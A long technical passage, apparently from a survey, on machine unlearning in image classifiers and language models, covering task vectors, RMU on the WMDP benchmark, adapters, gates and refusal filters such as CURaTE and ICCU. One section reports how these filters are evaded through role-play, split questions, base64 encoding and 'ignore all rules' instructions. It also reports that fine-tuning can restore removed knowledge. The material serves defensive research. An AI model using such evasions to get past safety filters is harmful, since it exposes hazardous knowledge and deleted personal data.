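The most relevant study is Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. They use "features" to mean those a network develops internally, not columns in the data. They deleted a fifth of the training images from an image classifier and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining. The influence-based method left the network's internal features very close to those of the original model. They then froze those features and trained a new final layer using half of the deleted images. The resulting classifier's behaviour on the whole deleted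 set differed from a retrained model's in much the same way as the original model's did.

The same closeness helped the model on new tasks. With a new final layer for recognizing flowers, it reached 89.7% accuracy, the same as the original model. Retraining gave 90.3%, and other unlearning methods gave as little as 75.5%. Influence updates may therefore preserve utility so well partly because they barely change the network. That is good for a company that only needs to remove ten digits, but it means that high accuracy after an update doesn't show that the data is gone.

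Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, used influence estimates to alter training images and then updated a classifier on them. In the most detailed test, even the best version classified all 5,000 deleted images correctly, while a model retrained without them got 94.6% right. The method failed at deletion in all three repetitions. Because it uses influence functions indirectly, its failure is only weak evidence against using them to correct the weights themselves.

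For a deep network, then, the company has to test the behaviour it wants to change. The researchers could do this in the *Alice* experiment because they knew the number and could measure its exposure. But a result from a network of 3.3 million weights is weak evidence about a language model with billions. *SIMU* (2025) also describes influence functions as too demanding and too inaccurate for models of that size.

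### When other features reveal the removed one

Even a perfect correction can leave much of a feature's influence in place. In the two-feature example, retraining without the client feature raised the weight on "deadline" from 0.875 to 1.333. Email B was urgent partly because of the client, and with that input gone, the deadline weight accounts for that part of the urgency too.

Mazhar and Galhotra (2025), in *CAFÉ*, measure this effect. They change the removed feature for a given person, work out how the person's other features would change as a result, and check whether the model's prediction changes. They trained a small neural network to predict income from census data, then retrained it without the column for sex. By their estimate, 94% of the influence of sex remained, mostly through a column of family relationships that includes the words "husband" and "wife". After they removed education,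 32% of its influence remained, and removing occupation as well reduced this only to 27%.

These estimates depend on assumptions about which features affect which, but regardless of those assumptions, a removed feature can still influence predictions through other features. Common checks miss this because they change only the removed feature, which the model no longer uses, so they always show zero influence. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026), body mass index was removed from a model of heart disease but still affected predictions through blood pressure, and more so for older people.

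The company could also remove every feature that depends on the unwanted one. When the unwanted feature is sex in the census data, Mazhar and Galhotra's most cautious version would also drop education, family status, employment and working hours, leaving little to predict income from.

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, instead treat the problem as a trade-off. They give the example of a recruiting model that went on favouring men after its developers had removed explicit references to gender, because it could recognize the names of women's colleges. Their method looks for an output $S$ that minimizes

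$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda\, I(S;Z),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the loss of useful information, $I(S;Z)$ is how much the output reveals about the attribute $Z$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A high $\lambda$ hides the attribute better but can make the model less useful. The company also needs to know everyone's gender to calculate the second term, so it has to process the sensitive attribute in order to remove it.

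Images have no column for gender, so *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024) trains one network to remove the attribute from images while a second tries to detect it. It then uses the result to make the original model forget the attribute.

The right standard depends on why the company wants the feature removed. A phone number is an arbitrary string that nobody can infer from the rest of an email, so overwriting it everywhere is enough. Sex, health and wealth correlate with many other features, so a model retrained without those columns can still discriminate. Matching such a model is too weak a standard if the aim is to stop discrimination.

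### Requests that a correction can't fulfil

Correcting features is not enough for a person who wants to be removed entirely. Overwriting a departing user's phone number, and even her name, leaves the model trained on everything else in her emails, including her opinions, her plans and her way of writing. The company can use the formulas to delete whole emails by leaving out the corrected versions, but this is ordinary sample deletion and has none of the advantages of correcting features. An author who withdraws permission to use a text also needs sample deletion, because every word of the text must be removed.

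A correction also requires the company to know exactly what to replace. Warnecke and colleagues note that their method can repair a leak only after someone has found it. A search for the digits would miss a number spelled out in words, and nobody can search for a leak they don't yet know about. They also warn that their method can't handle changes to millions of samples.

The abandoned merger is even harder to unlearn. The company could overwrite the other firm's name in every email, but it could not write a corrected version of every sentence that might reveal the merger.

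## Can a whole task or body of knowledge be removed in one operation?

The abandoned merger is one of many subjects that no list of samples fully covers. Liu gives two other examples. An artist who wants an image generator to stop imitating her style can supply some of her pictures, but not every copy and adaptation of them on the internet. A newspaper can list its articles, but not every text that quotes or retells them. The same problem arises with a series of novels, or with technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

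Task-level unlearning treats the available texts as examples of the subject. The company changes the model once, using a few hundred or thousand examples, and relies on that change to generalize to everything else the model has learned about the subject.

### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors. To remove the merger, the company would subtract a multiple of the change that further training on emails about it makes to the weights:

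$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{old}}).$$

$\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the weights after the extra training, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the change to subtract. If the extra training moves three of the weights from 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 to 2.3, −1.0 and 0.1, the task vector is (0.3, 0, −0.4). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new weights are 1.85, −1.0 and 0.7.

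Training first and subtracting afterwards is steadier than gradient ascent because ordinary training slows down as it succeeds. A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows the difference. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the weight starts at 1 and the learning rate is 1:

| Training steps | Weight after ordinary training | Weight after subtracting the change ($\lambda = 1$) | Probability of the right answer | Weight after gradient ascent | Probability of the right answer |
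|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 38% | −5.6 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4.6 | −2.6 | 7% | −95.6 | Practically 0 |

If the company trains ten times longer than necessary, the task vector becomes about two and a half times as long, while gradient ascent moves the weight about fifteen times as far. The company can also try several values of $\lambda$ without retraining, since each takes only a subtraction. But subtraction moves the weights to values that were never tested in training, so the company still has to check what else the model has lost.

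### How much subtraction removes

Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, a family of models that match images with descriptions. They removed eight abilities separately, including recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and used ImageNet to measure what remained of the model's general ability. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Change to the model | Accuracy on the removed task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
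|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random change of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |

The random change reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did. The loss of 2.6 percentage points may therefore come simply from the size of the weight change, rather than from any overlap between the removed task and the rest. Random guessing would average only about 5% on these tasks, so the removal was incomplete.

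The method also reduced a language model's tendency to write toxic text. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The original model's share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Gradient ascent cut the share to zero but destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

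Later work has made the vectors more precise and easier to reuse. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty to the extra training to keep different tasks' vectors apart. On a large CLIP model, this lowered accuracy on the removed tasks by another 10.18 percentage points without further reducing ImageNet accuracy.

A task vector normally fits only the model it came from. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) instead record how the extra training changes the match between images and descriptions, which they can measure on any model that compares the two. They then adjust a second model to show the opposite change. Removing a task this way lowered accuracy on it by 35.2 percentage points and accuracy on a control task by 4.5. If the same approach worked for language models, a company could reuse its work on the merger when it replaced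 its model.

### Deleting the directions that carry a class

Other methods work on a network's representations, the intermediate numbers it calculates from an input. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its final layer uses that list to choose a class. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and pictures of one class tend to lie along certain directions in that space.

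Lee, Park and colleagues, in *ESC*, remove a class by deleting those directions. They pass the forget set through the network, collect the representations in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they are largest. They delete the top few per cent and project every future representation onto the directions that are left:

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = U_P U_P^{\top}\, h(x),$$

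where $h(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$ and the columns of $U_P$ are the remaining directions.

Suppose a network represents each picture with only two numbers, and the unwanted class lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction moves a picture of the class from (3, 4) to (0, 0), which leaves the final layer no information for classifying it. A picture at (4, −3) doesn't move because it is at right angles to the deleted direction. But a picture of a related class at (4, 2) moves to (1.6, −1.2) and loses more than half its length. In the network that Lee and colleagues examined, every pair of classes overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

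They froze the representations and trained a new final layer on all the classes, including the removed one, to see what the representations still contained. The table shows the results for one class of CIFAR-10, measured on new images. ESC-T refines the method by training a mask to delete only parts of each direction. LAU was the fastest earlier method.

| Model | Removed class | Removed class, with a new final layer | Other classes |
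|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 44.4% | 86.0% |
| LAU | 0.1% | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| ESC | 10.7% | 8.2% | 85.6% |
| ESC-T | 0% | 25.1% | 86.1% |

Replacing the final layer after LAU brings back almost all of the class that LAU appears to remove completely. Lee and colleagues found that most methods mainly change the final layer, because that is the easiest way to make the output wrong.

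The retrained reference had never seen the class, but its representations still separated nearly half of the pictures correctly. A network that has learned to tell cats from horses has learned much of what it needs to recognize dogs. ESC therefore removes more than retraining would. That suits a company that wants to remove an ability, but it goes beyond what a user can claim because the company trained on her data.

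ESC needs only the forget set and a single pass over it, which makes it about nine times as fast as LAU. The loss of accuracy on other classes varies. When Lee and colleagues removed ten of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy on the others fell from 79.7% to 74.2%, compared with 78.9% after retraining. ESC also doesn't change the layers before the projection, so anyone who has the weights could read the representations those layers produce. The method therefore protects a model on the company's servers better than one that people can download.

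### Steering a language model away from hazardous knowledge

Language models don't have a separate class for each subject, but researchers can still change how a model represents text about a subject. The best-known method for doing this, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), grew out of work on dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published an early version, called CUT, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the most dangerous kind, so that the test doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

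RMU trains the model with a loss in two parts. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, the first part pushes the representation of hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. The second keeps the representation of harmless text where it was:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|^2.$$

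Here $h_\theta$ is the representation at one layer of the model being trained, and $h_0$ is the representation at the same layer of the original model. The random vector $u$ has length 1, $c$ sets how far to push the representation, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the harmless text relative to the hazardous text. Both terms of the loss are squared distances, so the loss cannot fall below zero and the update has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent.

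The early form used a more meaningful target. Li and colleagues compared the model's representation of a prompt that called it a novice in a subject with one that called it an expert, and pushed hazardous text in the direction of the novice. They changed only three layers. Guessing would score 25% on the questions:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
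| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The best of three earlier methods on biosecurity left Zephyr-7B at 45.2% and lowered general knowledge to 53.7%.

Newer methods lose less general knowledge, though the loss was already small. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the model's representations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the general knowledge score from 58.9% to 58.1%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower hazardous knowledge scores than RMU on two models and slightly higher general knowledge scores, though general knowledge was still worse than before unlearning.

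The choice of direction can also change unrelated behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous subjects and also did better on a test of truthful answers. That improvement was deliberate, but a company that picks a vector at random can't be sure the side effects will be welcome.

### Does the removal reach what nobody listed?

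The main advantage claimed for task-level unlearning over deleting emails one by one is that it also covers samples nobody has listed. Li and colleagues have good evidence for this. They trained on scientific papers and computer code and used none of the test questions in training. They also tested 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld from publication because the content was too sensitive, and accuracy fell about as far on these as on the public ones.

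*RippleBench* (2025) concludes that current unlearning methods suppress certain ways of phrasing a subject more than the knowledge behind them. It tested Llama 3 models on questions at increasing distances from the biosecurity questions in WMDP. Accuracy dropped close to the removed subject and, for nearly all methods, recovered further away, as it should. But accuracy fell much less on questions that covered the same topics in a different form than on the WMDP questions.

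The two results may be compatible. The withheld questions came from the same experts and had the same format as the public ones, so they test whether removal extends to new facts, but not whether it extends to new kinds of question. To check that the merger had been removed, the company would have to ask about it in many ways, for example by the other firm's name, by the date of a meeting, or through a request to continue an innocent-looking email.

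### Where a subject ends

Removing a subject also damages related knowledge, because nobody can say exactly where the subject ends. After Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. A small drop in the average score for general knowledge can therefore hide a large loss in closely related fields. People who defend against attacks work in these same fields.

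The retain set is meant to separate the knowledge to keep from the knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but found that the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because retained text that was too similar to the removed knowledge taught it to the model again. Wikipedia text, however, gives the method little information about which parts of virology to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU itself, which disturbs all parts of a representation alike, even where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap.

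Li and colleagues decided not to try removing chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They suggest that a provider could instead offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Erasing a concept from an image generator can remove too little or too much. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), models that could no longer draw a refrigerator when asked for one still drew it when asked for a "large red metallic refrigerator". After researchers erased "green broccoli", the models also lost the ability to draw a green handbag.

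Stories may be harder still to remove. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) finds books more difficult to remove than news articles and attributes this to the facts of a long narrative being more closely tied to general language ability. This fits the heavy losses that Wuerkaixi and colleagues saw with the Harry Potter novels. The merger is probably somewhere in between, because its names and dates are specific, but the emails also contain ordinary talk about contracts and budgets.

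### What survives below the output

A model that answers at chance level may still contain the knowledge. Li and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers on the representations at every layer of their unlearned models. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, which suggested to Li and colleagues that the method did more than hide the answers. But they also reported that it did not stop openly available models from relearning the knowledge.

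Later findings are less encouraging. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarizes them, noting that further training can often restore removed knowledge and that much information may remain in the weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) traces part of the problem to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word in a model. Most methods don't change these. Editing them too made 18 concepts harder to relearn, but did not prevent relearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods for removing hazardous knowledge fail when the model is compressed to four bits, so the problem Xu and colleagues found with single records also affects whole subjects.

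How much survives depends on the kind of change. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) compares 31 image generators from which developers had erased a concept, using a score that is higher the more deeply the concept has gone:

| How the developers erased the concept | Average depth of removal |
|---|---|
| Further training | 257.6 |
| Direct calculation of new weights | 145.9 |
| Steering while the model generates an image | 4.2 |

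Steering left the concept almost untouched inside the model. Methods that redirect a language model's representations at run time probably do the same, since they don't change its weights. Like a filter that refuses questions, these methods offer no protection once other people have the weights.

### A subject and a person's record

Removing knowledge of the merger would not satisfy the woman who closed her account. Some of her emails mention it, but they also contain her address and holiday plans, which the model could still reveal. Even the sentences about the merger might leave traces that a test of the model's knowledge would miss. Li and colleagues distinguish their aim of removing a whole range of knowledge using limited examples from unlearning for privacy, which starts from the particular data that must be removed.

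ESC shows how poorly the two aims can match. Lee and colleagues also used it to delete a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, which took 2.2 seconds, compared with about 45 minutes for retraining. The resulting model still classified every deleted image correctly, while the retrained reference got 95.6% right. Images picked at random from all ten classes share no direction that sets them apart from the rest, so ESC had little to delete. In a test of whether an attacker could recognize deleted images as training data, ESC scored 73.4, close to retraining's 74.6. The evidence is therefore mixed, but a company could not use this result to prove that any one image was gone.

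Liu argues that weaker evidence is acceptable when a developer wants to correct a model than when someone has a legal right to withdraw data. By that standard, task-level unlearning may be good enough for the merger, which the company wants removed from the model for its own reasons. But a departing user needs her own emails removed, in a batch or one at a time.

### Removing several subjects in turn

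Damage can also accumulate across task-level removals, as it did with plain task vectors in the five-request TOFU experiment. SKU, a variant designed to protect retained knowledge, did even worse, and its utility fell from 0.524 to 0.222. ALKN, which also builds on task vectors, avoided most of the loss. The requests all concerned groups of invented authors, so they were more alike than requests about, say, a merger and a product recall would be.

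Similarity probably matters because changes in the same direction move the weights furthest. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors of different tasks were nearly at right angles, except for related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition or two sets of satellite images.

The company can avoid one source of damage by calculating every vector from the original model, which also makes the order of the requests irrelevant. Wuerkaixi and colleagues instead calculated each vector after the previous request, when the model had already half forgotten the next group. Even with vectors from the original model, the subtractions can still interfere with one another, as additions do. When Ilharco and colleagues added two task vectors to a model, it kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialized models, and with eight it kept 91.2%.

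Deleting directions has a different limit, because each new subject uses up some of the available directions. Overlapping requests don't compound the way they do with gradient ascent, since deleting the same direction twice has no further effect. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, deleting the top 1.7% of directions gave the best results. If each request took that share and none overlapped, no directions would remain after 59 requests.

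*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* compared erasing a set of related objects from image generators all at once with erasing them one after another. The models still generated chairs and dining tables after the joint erasure, while gradual erasure removed them more reliably. The comparison measured forgetting rather than retained ability, so it doesn't contradict the losses on TOFU. Li and colleagues used an approach between these two, alternating between updates on their two hazardous subjects, biosecurity and cybersecurity, within a single run. A company that already knows it must remove both the merger and another topic could do the same.

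## Can removals be kept in separate components so that they do not disturb each other?

Successive removals interfere because they change the same weights. A company could avoid this by giving each removal its own component, such as an add-on module or an entry in a filter. The hundredth request would then not start from weights that 99 earlier requests had altered. Unlike SISA, which splits the whole model, newer designs keep one main model and separate only the removal components.

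### An adapter with a detector for each request

Gao and colleagues designed a method called O3 for sequential requests. It freezes the language model and adds a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product adjusts the output of a much larger weight matrix $W$. For an internal input $h$, the layer computes

$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,ABh,$$

where $w(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the adapter acts on the user's query $x$. The company trains the adapter to give refusals or random answers about the forget set and needs no retain set. For Llama-2-7B, the adapter has 20 million weights, about 0.3% as many as the model.

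For each request, the company trains a detector, a small language model that measures how closely a query resembles the deleted texts. O3 runs every detector on every query and uses the highest score to determine $w(x)$. The adapter should switch on for a question about a departed user but stay off for one about cooking.

Only the detectors are fully separate. All the requests share one adapter, and each starts from the version left by the previous one. To limit interference, Gao and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the columns of the new $A$ towards right angles with those of the previous version. In a test on sorting customer queries by purpose, the model classified 97.0% of retained queries correctly with the penalty and 21.8% without it. On science questions, the penalty made a difference of one percentage point.

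In its developers' own tests, O3 removed ten TOFU authors in five requests with little loss of accuracy on the retained authors. Accuracy on retained authors was 85.7% after the first request and 85.2% after the last, when accuracy on the deleted data was 17.0%. A method that trained the whole model to refuse ended at 54.2% on the deleted data and 75.2% on retained authors, even though it used retained data.

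Other researchers got worse results with O3. In the TOFU experiment in *CURaTE*, the overlap between O3's answers and the correct ones about retained authors fell from 0.973 to 0.338 after one request and to 0.093 after two. On science questions, O3 kept other knowledge but often answered reworded questions about the deleted subjects. Pan and Wang (2026) found in *ICCU* that O3 lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's general knowledge score from 60.6% to 49.8%. O3's detectors may explain much of this, since they can miss a reworded question or switch the adapter on for a harmless one.

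The detectors also add computation to each query. Gao and colleagues put the increase at 5.6%, but this appears to cover a single detector. A hundred detectors of that size would need about five times as much computation as the language model itself. They estimate that using the language model's own representations instead of a separate detector model could cut the extra computation by about 95%.

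### A gate for each request

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, separate the removals more completely. Their method, GRUN, trains an independent module for each request and adds up the modules' effects:

$$\Phi^{M}(h) = h + c\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(h)\,\phi_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the model's representation of the last token of the query at a given layer, and $M$ is the number of requests so far. The term $\phi_j(h)$ is the change that module $j$ would make to the representation, for example to steer the model towards "I don't know". The gate $g_j(h)$ controls how much of that change is applied, and is trained towards 1 for the data in request $j$ and towards 0 for retained data. The coefficient $c$ scales the whole sum, and the company lowers it as requests accumulate.

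Each change has the form

$$\phi_j(h) = R_j^{\top}\,(W_j h + b_j - R_j h).$$

The matrix $R_j$ selects a few directions in the representation (four in the experiments). $R_j h$ is the current position along those directions and $W_j h + b_j$ is the target position, so the difference moves the representation from its current position to the target.

The modules are less than 0.05% of the model's size and act at only three of the later layers. When Ren and colleagues used NPO to remove 5% of TOFU's authors from Llama 3.1, it took 0.19 GPU-hours with GRUN and 3.96 without it. The model also forgot more and kept more utility with GRUN. In a sequence of six requests, each covering 5% of the TOFU data, the model forgot roughly as much with GRUN as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept far more utility.

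Six requests may be too few to reveal a weakness in the sum. At the last layer, the gates let through about 0.01 to 0.02 of their change for retained data, and these small leaks add up. Suppose every irrelevant gate opens by 0.02, the relevant one opens fully, and all the modules push in the same direction, which is plausible if they all lead to a refusal. Leaving out $c$, the total change would be:

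| Requests | Ordinary query | Query about deleted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.98 |

Lowering $c$ shrinks both columns by the same proportion, so it can't restore the difference between them. The company could instead treat any gate below, say, 0.5 as closed.

Another problem is that Ren and colleagues tune $c$ by checking that the model still does not output the deleted data. They consider this reasonable because the developer has that data, but to repeat the check after each new request, the company would have to keep the emails it had promised to delete.

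### Filters that recognize forbidden questions

The simplest way to prevent interference is to leave the language model unchanged and screen the queries. *CURaTE* does this with an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The company stores the embedding of each removal request in a database. When a user asks a question, a filter compares the question's embedding with all the stored ones and returns a refusal if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, typically 0.8 or 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

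The company trains the embedding model once, before any requests arrive, using 6,000 general questions and variations of them written by another language model. Some variations mean the same thing in different words, and others look similar but have different answers. When the filter was trained without the similar-looking ones, it caught almost every forbidden question, but only 58% of its refusals were justified. Including them raised that figure to 90%, and the filter caught 93% of forbidden questions.

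Since the weights never change, repeated removals don't reduce general ability. The filter showed no decline over ten rounds of requests, each concerning three people. After three rounds on TOFU, the overlap with correct answers was 0.043 for deleted authors and 0.961 for retained authors, whose overlap was 0.973 before unlearning. Performance does drop on harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. In a test on false beliefs, overlap with the correct answers to such questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

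Pan and Wang's method, ICCU, uses written rules instead of stored requests. It sorts the texts in a request into clusters and asks a language model to write a one-sentence rule describing each cluster. One rule covers requests for detailed instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The company keeps the rules and the average embedding of each cluster, and discards the texts.

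ICCU checks a question in two stages. If the question's embedding is far from every cluster, the model answers normally. If it is close to one, a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies. This second check reduced mistaken refusals on general knowledge questions from 5.0% to 3.1%. It also lets people inspect the rules and delete one if a request is withdrawn.

Pan and Wang ran a longer sequence of 20 requests, covering 100 TOFU authors and producing 400 rules. The refusal rate for any earlier request changed by at most 0.02 as later ones arrived. Mistaken refusals about retained authors rose from 2% to as much as 5%, so the requests were not entirely independent. One possible reason is that all clusters share a distance threshold, which new requests can raise but never lower. A request with widely scattered texts therefore makes the first check less selective for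 all clusters.

### What gets past a filter

A filter that catches 93% of forbidden questions still lets one in fourteen through, and people can try to evade it. At a threshold of 0.8, *CURaTE* caught 78% of questions disguised as role-play but only 41% of those split into several parts. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and just over 65%, at the risk of refusing more harmless questions. Encoding a question in base64, which writes data as letters and digits, largely hid its meaning from the filter. ICCU stayed reliable when Pan and Wang reworded questions, translated them into French, Portuguese or Russian, or added instructions to ignore all rules.

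The email model has a different problem, because it can leak personal data without being asked a question. A user might type "You can reach me on" and the model might complete the sentence with someone else's phone number. A filter on queries would let those words through because they don't resemble a deletion request, so the company would do better to search the output for the number.

Delay also grows with the number of requests, although slowly. Comparing a question with a million stored embeddings took 623 milliseconds. An approximate search took 115 milliseconds but found only about 79% of the ten closest entries, so it could miss more forbidden questions. Storage is a minor concern, since a million embeddings of 768 numbers take about 3 gigabytes. ICCU added an average of 45 milliseconds to general knowledge questions and 116 to 204 milliseconds to questions about hazardous subjects,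 which usually needed the second check.

Both filters keep some record of the material to be forgotten. CURaTE stores an embedding of each request. ICCU discards the original texts, but a rule precise enough to recognize questions about one former user would probably have to include that user's name.

### Does suppression count as unlearning?

O3, GRUN and the two filters leave the deleted data's influence in the original weights, which still work without the add-on. Researchers disagree about whether such methods should count as unlearning.

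*CURaTE* argues for a broader definition, called behavioural unlearning, which aims to stop the system from revealing the information. Gao and colleagues argue that exact removal is often unnecessary and impractical. If a model runs on a company's servers, outsiders can't tell whether the company is using the unlearned version or the original. Gao and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs that each answer came from the promised system. These proofs would work equally well for a retrained model and for one with an adapter, but the team has not yet built them for O3.

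Evidence also suggests that changing the weights often only suppresses data. Ren and colleagues trained models on invented authors, used gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty or NPO to remove some of them, and compared the removed authors with authors the models had never seen. Questions about the removed authors produced representations far from all the others, whereas a model that had forgotten them would treat both groups alike. When the researchers put such a question next to an ordinary one, the models often failed to answer either. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized the deleted data and treated it as a signal to withhold an answer.

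The opposite view follows from the usual definition of unlearning, which compares the result with a model retrained without the deleted data. A model trained without the woman's emails would need no filter, because it would not have learned what they said. Pan and Wang acknowledge that under ICCU the knowledge stays in the weights. A refusal can also reveal something that a retrained model would not. If the system answers questions about every employee except one, her colleagues can guess that she asked for deletion.

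Which definition matters depends on why the company wants the data removed. Suppression can be enough to stop the model from giving out a phone number or repeating a false claim, provided that it catches nearly every attempt and everyone uses the model through the company's servers. It works within a fraction of a second.

Suppression is not enough when the company plans to publish the weights, when someone might steal them, or when the company wants to build a new model from the old one. It also doesn't satisfy a user or author who objects to the company benefiting from her work, because the model still uses what it learned from that work. Many methods that change the weights also fail to remove data completely, so they too need testing against a retrained reference, and a company with a strict duty to erase may have to retrain.

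### Training a model so that parts can be removed

A developer can make later removal easier by controlling where the model stores certain knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this during training. Ordinarily, each training text can change every weight. Gradient routing applies a mask that blocks or weakens some of these changes, so texts on a chosen subject mainly affect a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

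Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and treated the articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to work without them.
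- The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training left the model worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. On general subjects, the model performed about as well as it would have with 5% less training.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. The model with the deleted part needed 350 steps of further training to regain biology, the same as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, which redirects representations, needed 50.

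Imperfect labels did surprisingly little harm. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the labelled examples had trained certain weights on Spanish, the unlabelled ones mostly changed those same weights. Larger models retained less of the unlabelled Spanish, but the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

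*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable subjects and to models of up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every subject. In the main test on real data, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch off any combination of modules, for example to offer virology only to approved researchers.

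Performance here means the share of ordinary training that would give the same result. In a test on children's stories, subjects whose modules were on scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.96 for models trained specifically to include them. With its module off, one subject scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen it. These last two scores are high because a model can predict much of an unfamiliar kind of story from other stories. With between 4 and 20 removable subjects, general performance stayed at about 0.88, so using the modules reduced performance roughly as much as cutting training by 12%.

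GRAM needs only one training run, however many combinations the developer wants to offer. Training five separate models on filtered data would take five times as much computation. Removal worked better in the larger models, where switching off a module lowered performance on its subject further while other subjects lost little.

Unlike SISA, neither method achieves exact unlearning. In GRAM's test on real data, about half of the batches on removable subjects also updated the shared part of the model. Shilov and colleagues kept labelled biology articles from changing the shared weights directly, but most other articles trained those weights while the biology part was active, so that part could still influence them. Deleting a module removes most of an ability but does not prove that any particular text no longer affects the model. Unlike a filter, it does make the model safer to publish, because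 no one can switch the deleted weights back on.

### Who can know in advance what will have to go?

The developer has to choose the removable subjects before training starts. This is feasible for hazardous knowledge, since a developer can predict that virology and cybersecurity will need special treatment. It could also work for a newspaper archive whose licence will expire on a known date. But the email company may have had no reason to expect the merger to fail when it trained its model. It could have reserved a module only if its lawyers had already labelled the emails as confidential.

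*EMO* (2026) tries to avoid labels, because they can be ambiguous and hard to obtain. It trains a network of many small sub-networks, called experts, and restricts all the words in a document to the same limited group of experts. Groups then specialize without anyone naming the subjects in advance. A company might later find a group that handles contracts, but probably not one that handles only this merger. Shilov and colleagues mention another approach, by Schoepf and others, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training, so the company doesn't have to predict the subject.

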